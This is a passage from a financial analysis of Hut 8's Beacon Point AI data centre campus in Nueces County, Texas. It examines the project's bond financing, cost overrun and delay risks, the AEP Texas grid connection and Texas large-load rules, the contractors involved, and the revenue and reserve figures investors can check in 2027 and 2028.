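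A small equity stake leaves little money to absorb mistakes. Clifford Chance says both Hut 8 bonds rely on a guaranteed maximum price, under which the builder normally pays if the agreed work costs more than a set amount. Such guarantees usually don't cover changes the owner asks for or items outside the contract, and they depend on the builder's ability to pay. Jacobs should bear the ordinary overruns at Beacon Point, but the subsidiary would have to pay for anything excluded.

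If it needed an extra 10% of the $3.65 billion, or $365 million, and could borrow this on the same terms as the notes, yearly payments would rise by about $41 million to $520 million. Coverage in lease year 3 would fall from 1.17 to 1.08. But investors might refuse to lend more, and the indenture restricts further borrowing. Hut 8 would then have to provide the money, which it could do by using its own cash, selling bitcoin or issuing shares. Hut 8's announcement of the notes lists both cost overruns and possible dilution from issuing shares among its risks.

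Hut 8 can probably help less than its reported holdings suggest. At the end of June 2026 it reported $7.6 billion in cash, restricted cash and bitcoin, excluding American Bitcoin's holdings. But it had raised $7.5 billion from the two bonds in the previous ten weeks, and much of that was probably set aside to build the two data centres and pay the bonds' interest.

Shareholders may also have been diluted in another way. On the first-quarter call, Hut 8 said its only debt with a claim on the parent company was a convertible note held by the investment firm Coatue. The note was "deeply in the money", so Coatue could exchange it for shares worth much more than the debt. A month later, Hut 8 said the parent had no recourse debt. Coatue had probably converted the note by then, which would help explain the change but would also have diluted other shareholders. This doesn't contradict Hut 8's claim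 about Beacon Point.

### What shareholders would lose if the project failed

If Beacon Point DC defaulted, the noteholders could take the first building and its lease. Hut 8 would lose whatever it had invested in them, but the noteholders could not pursue it for any shortfall. Hut 8 would keep its other businesses and, because of the exclusions from the collateral, probably the land and grid capacity for the second phase.

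Shareholders would lose more than their original investment, because they would also give up the rent left after debt payments. On the level schedule, noteholders would receive about $6.65 billion of the first lease's $9.8 billion in base-term rent, not counting interest paid from the construction reserve. Hut 8 would receive the other $3.2 billion or so, before taxes and head-office costs, mostly in the 2030s and early 2040s. Shareholders would also lose a building that would be debt-free in 2042, and any renewal rent.

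With that much at stake, Hut 8 would have good reason to rescue the project even though the notes don't oblige it to. Non-recourse debt lets it walk away, an option that is most valuable if the building's problems cost more than the building is worth. Shareholders should expect Hut 8 to put in more money if the overrun or delay is moderate.

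## What must be built and funded before the rent arrives

In early December 2026 Beacon Point was still a construction site. Before Nvidia owes rent on a hall there, AEP Texas has to connect the site, Jacobs has to finish the hall, and the power and cooling equipment has to pass its tests. Hut 8 also needs to fund a second building, which the June notes don't cover.

### The timetable

In its 4 November summary of third-quarter results, Hut 8 (2026) said it was moving its contracted projects towards delivery. This doesn't confirm any particular date. Hut 8's dates for Beacon Point in this table come from its announcements between May and August.

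| When | What should happen |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | Beacon Point receives its first power |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Hut 8 hands over the first hall at River Bend and finishes the building for its December tenant |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Hut 8 hands over the first hall of Beacon Point's first phase |
| Mid-April 2028 | The last hall of the first phase opens, judging by the interest reserve |
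| Second quarter of 2028 | Hut 8 hands over the first hall of the second phase |
| Early 2029 | The last hall of the second phase opens, if work goes at the first phase's pace |

In July Hut 8 said first power was still on schedule. The plan leaves three to nine months between first power and the first handover, depending on when in their respective quarters the two events fall. Much of that time should go on testing. Engineers switch on the substation and then the electrical equipment in the hall, then test the cooling with heaters that stand in for the tenant's computers. They can do little of this at full load without the grid, so a delay to first power would probably delay the handover too.

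In August Hut 8 (2026) counted 1,330 MW of utility capacity, all of River Bend and Beacon Point, as in active construction. That category covers both sites that are nearly finished and sites where builders have just started clearing land. It includes the second phase's 500 MW, which was added only after 30 June, according to a note in Hut 8 (2026). In July the company described the work there as site preparation.

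River Bend will give the earliest evidence of whether Hut 8 can deliver on time, because its first hall is due a quarter before Beacon Point's and Hut 8 is building it the same way. The December project is a weaker guide because a Hut 8 affiliate is doing the construction, secwatch.observer reports, so success there would show little about Jacobs. The December project also gives Hut 8 a third large project to manage while Beacon Point's first hall should be nearing completion.

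### What the AEP Texas agreement secures

Hut 8 describes its contract with AEP Texas as an interconnection agreement for "electric delivery service". In most of Texas, companies that own the wires deliver electricity but don't sell it. The agreement therefore covers delivery of 1,000 MW to Beacon Point, but someone still has to buy the electricity. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant should pay for it, so high power prices would hurt Nvidia or Lambda before they hurt Hut 8.

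The agreement covers both phases, which is an advantage over a developer that has signed a tenant but is still waiting for a connection. However, a contract for 1,000 MW doesn't mean that much power is already available at the site.

The detailed terms of Hut 8's agreement with AEP Texas don't appear to be public. In such agreements, the utility usually commits to build the lines and equipment for a stated load once the customer has paid its share or posted security. The connection date is usually only a target, so if AEP Texas finished late, Hut 8 would probably have no claim against it for the lost rent.

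Hut 8 needs the grid connection in stages. If the first phase's six halls are equal in size, each has about 59 MW of IT capacity and needs about 83 MW from the grid, a twelfth of the full 1,000 MW. An announcement of first power in early 2027 could therefore be accurate even if most of the connection were unfinished. Hut 8 needs about 500 MW by April 2028 and all 1,000 MW by early 2029.

Hut 8 is also responsible for some of the electrical work. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented the banks buying the June notes for resale, lists the "related substation" among the things the notes pay for. A substation lowers the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the campus can use. AEP Texas could finish its part on time while Hut 8 is late with the substation, or the reverse.

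Texas also tightened its rules for large electricity users in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. The law makes applicants pay for studies, show that they control their site and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. These rules mainly deter speculative projects, and Beacon Point is not speculative because it has a signed agreement and a tenant for every megawatt.

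The law's rules on cutting power matter more for Beacon Point. For large loads that connect after 2025, the local utility must be able to cut their power when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. Before ordering blackouts, the operator can also tell some large users to switch to their backup generators or reduce demand. Beacon Point should fall under these provisions because its first power is due in 2027. The law left many details to the state's Public Utility Commission, including how much security applicants must post, so a site's costs depend partly on the commission's rules.

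Emergency cuts should be rare, and a few hours without grid power would not by itself threaten a 15-year lease. The effect on rent depends on whether the lease treats a cut ordered by the grid operator as the landlord's failure. Landlords usually try to exclude events outside their control. If Hut 8's lease does not exclude these cuts, the company bears the risk and can reduce it only with batteries or generators.

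### Who builds the halls

Hut 8 calls American Electric Power (AEP Texas's parent), Vertiv and Jacobs its "Tier 1 counterparties". AEP Texas is involved because it owns the local wires, so Hut 8 chose only Vertiv and Jacobs. Both are large, established companies, which matters because Hut 8 had never opened an AI data centre of this size.

Jacobs Project Management Co signed the first-phase construction contract, according to King & Spalding. If it is a subsidiary with few assets, its promise to absorb cost overruns is worth much more with a guarantee from the Jacobs parent company. Hut 8's lenders would have had good reason to ask for one.

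Cahill describes the first phase as a "turnkey" data centre, meaning the tenant should be able to move its computers straight in. Hut 8 must therefore deliver working power and cooling as well as a building. Vertiv makes power and cooling equipment, and King & Spalding describes Vertiv's role as supporting the "critical digital infrastructure systems". That could mean only supplying the equipment, or also helping to install and run it.

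Transformers, switchgear and large cooling units can take a year or more to arrive. Hut 8 said in July that it had "procured" the long-lead equipment. That reduces one of the main schedule risks, though "procured" may mean ordered but not yet delivered. Buying equipment early can also make the buyer responsible for it. If Hut 8 bought it directly and it arrives late or faulty, Jacobs may be entitled to more time and money.

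Nvidia's DSX design has a similar trade-off. It gives Jacobs and Vertiv a template and makes it less likely that Hut 8 will build a hall that doesn't suit the tenant's chips, but the template can change. In the July announcement, carried by the share-trading platform Webull, Hut 8 said it had designed the campus around its tenant's "evolving requirements" throughout development. The redesign from 224 MW to 352 MW helped Hut 8 because it came before the lease and increased the rent. A change after the walls are up could delay the opening without increasing the rent, unless the lease makes the tenant pay for changes it requests.

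King & Spalding's account covers only the construction contract for the first phase. For the second, Hut 8 promises the "partnership-driven model" it used at River Bend and in the first phase, which suggests that Jacobs and Vertiv will return. Jacobs would already have workers and subcontractors in Nueces County, and the second building should be nearly a copy of the first. However, the rent on the second building is fixed, so if Hut 8 agreed the rent before it agreed a construction price, any rise in labour or equipment costs in between would reduce its return.

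### Paying for the second phase

Hut 8 doesn't appear to have announced a bond or construction loan specifically for the second phase by early December 2026. But it said in its third-quarter summary that it had expanded its "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity". "Committed" normally means that a lender has signed an agreement to provide money when asked, so Hut 8 may have a credit line that could pay for early work.

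Hut 8 sold the first-phase notes five quarters before the first hall was due. The same gap before the second quarter of 2028 would put the next bond sale in the first quarter of 2027, so the lack of a bond isn't a warning sign yet. Until then, Hut 8 has to pay for site preparation and equipment from other sources. It could reimburse itself from the bond later, as it did at River Bend.

The second building has the same IT capacity as the first, so it would need about the same $4.25 billion of debt and, by the earlier estimate, about $220 million from Hut 8. The actual amounts could be lower if the first phase's substation serves both buildings, or higher if construction costs have risen.

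The interest rate is harder to predict, because Treasury yields can move quickly. *Hut 8 (HUT) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, from 24/7 Wall St., includes an October headline about surging yields. The next table shows the effect of one extra percentage point of interest on $4.25 billion of debt structured like the first-phase notes.

| | At 6.129% | At 7.129% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest before repayments begin | $260m | $303m |
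| Reserve for 666 days of interest | $482m | $561m |
| Level yearly payments once repayments begin | $479m | $507m |
| Coverage in lease year 3 | 1.17 | 1.11 |

The extra percentage point of interest costs $42.5 million a year at first. Once repayments begin, it raises the yearly payment by about $28 million, because the payments are spread evenly and the subsidiary repays principal more slowly in the early years. Over the life of the notes, it adds about $510 million. Hut 8 would also have to set aside another $79 million for interest during construction, so it would have to borrow more or have less to build with.

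That would hurt shareholders but wouldn't stop the project. The rent would still cover the payments, and Hut 8 could borrow a little less to restore the margin. Demand for the first notes was also strong. Hut 8 described the sale as "substantially oversubscribed", so some investors got fewer notes than they wanted. A second sale would need investors to accept more risk, since it would take Hut 8's project bonds to $11.75 billion. Holders of the first Beacon Point notes who bought again would double their exposure to one campus and one tenant.

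Daodu (2026) reports in *Hut 8 Sold 3,102 Bitcoin to Buy Back $250 Million* that Hut 8 sold the bitcoin to finance a share buyback. The buyback is slightly larger than the company's estimated contribution to the second phase. It could mean that management, which knows its lenders' plans better than outsiders do, sees no shortage of cash. But it leaves Hut 8 with smaller reserves if both buildings run over budget.

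Hut 8's shares fell about 23% in a day in early November, to $48.94, and 24/7 Wall St. put the company's market value at $7.9 billion. If Hut 8 had to cover a $365 million overrun by issuing shares at that valuation, it would be selling the equivalent of nearly 5% of the company. If it had bought back the same number of shares earlier at a higher price, it would lose the difference.

### If the halls are late

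If construction runs late, the rent will almost certainly be late too, because Nvidia's August filing says its leases start when construction is complete. Hut 8 hasn't published the rest of the delay terms for Beacon Point.

Large data centre leases usually deal with late delivery in stages. The landlord has a target date for each hall and often a grace period after it. After that, the tenant earns credits, for example a day of free rent for every day of delay. If the hall still isn't ready by a final deadline, the tenant can cancel the lease on that hall or sometimes on the whole building. Landlords normally get extra time if the tenant caused the delay or if it was caused by an event such as a hurricane, which is a real possibility near Corpus Christi.

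Some landlords get better terms. Oracle's Michigan lease, for example, sets a fixed date for rent to start. Beacon Point evidently has no such date, and it isn't known whether its tenant can cancel if delivery is late.

To see how much the credits could matter, suppose the first phase's six halls are equal in size and due to open at even intervals between the end of September 2027 and mid-April 2028, but each opens six months late. The reserve for construction interest would still run out in mid-April 2028, and the subsidiary would owe about $130 million of interest over the next six months. The halls that opened would bring in about $139 million of rent over the same period, just enough to cover the interest.

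With a penalty of one day of free rent for each day of delay, the subsidiary would collect only about $4 million in those six months and would be about $127 million short. In this example, the penalty adds more to the shortfall than the delay itself. The subsidiary's other reserves should hold about $120 million, which wouldn't quite cover the shortfall, so Hut 8 would probably put in the rest.

Jacobs might pay part of the cost of a delay. Construction contracts often make the builder pay a fixed sum for each day it is late, up to a limit, but the builder normally owes nothing if the utility or the owner caused the delay. Hut 8 would be worst off if nobody had to compensate it. For example, if AEP Texas connected the site late, the lease might give Hut 8 more time and so protect it from cancellation, but Hut 8 would still have to pay the interest.

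Even if Hut 8 recovers all the delayed rent at the end of the lease, a six-month wait would lower the present value of the first lease's base-term rent, discounted at the notes' interest rate, by about $180 million before any credits.

### Signs to check in 2027 and 2028

There will probably be press releases when the site first receives power and when the first hall is handed over. The useful details will be how many megawatts AEP Texas has connected and whether rent has started, because a landlord can announce that a hall is finished before the tenant has accepted it.

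Rent in the quarterly accounts is stronger evidence. With reported rent spread evenly over the base term, one 59 MW hall should add about $27 million of revenue in its first full quarter, compared with about $22 million in cash rent. A whole building should add about $164 million a quarter. Revenue well below these figures would suggest fewer megawatts in service or rent credits for late delivery.

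Cipher Digital, another former miner, reached this stage in the third quarter of 2026, NewsBTC reports. Core Scientific went further and disclosed how much capacity it was billing for. Its colocation revenue, from customers who house their computers in its buildings, rose nearly 60% in a quarter to $215.4 million on 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That is about $148 per kilowatt per month, but it isn't directly comparable with Beacon Point's $125, because colocation revenue can include electricity costs passed on to customers and the capacity may have grown during the quarter. If Hut 8 also published its billed megawatts, readers could check both its rent and its progress. Reported revenue at Beacon Point should be about $155 per kilowatt per month, the 15-year average.

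Draws on the interest reserve are normal, since Hut 8 set the money aside to be spent. The amount to expect follows from the notes' terms:

| After the interest payment of | Construction interest reserve should hold |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | $358m |
| 30 May 2027 | $228m |
| 30 November 2027 | $98m |

The last $98 million covers interest up to 15 April 2028. These figures ignore any income the reserve earns. A lower balance, or a top-up from Hut 8, would be a sign of trouble. Shareholders may find either hard to see because Hut 8 sold the notes privately to large investors, so the subsidiary may not have to publish its own accounts. Hut 8's total for restricted cash also includes River Bend's money.

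A change in Moody's rating would be easier to spot, but the reason for it matters more. A downgrade caused by construction delays would affect one project, while one caused by a decline in the tenant's credit would affect both leases and could make the second phase much harder to finance.

Hut 8's accounts show almost no income from these leases yet. The company had signed $26.6 billion of AI leases by July, but analysts expected the division that will collect the rent to report only $5 million of revenue in 2026, half as much as the year before, according to Verma and Mohanty (2026) in *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection*. They expected the computing division, which mainly mines bitcoin, to bring in $285 million of the company's $299 million total. The low rental revenue isn't evidence of a problem, because tenants don't owe rent until their halls are finished.

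The same analysts forecast $239 million for the division in 2027 and $1.2 billion in 2028. The 2028 forecast leaves almost no room for delay. Hut 8 would report about $1.22 billion from River Bend and the two Beacon Point buildings if River Bend were fully open all year and both Beacon Point buildings opened on the even schedule used above, with the second starting at the end of June 2028. If every Beacon Point hall opened three months late, the total would fall to about $1.0 billion, even without rent credits.
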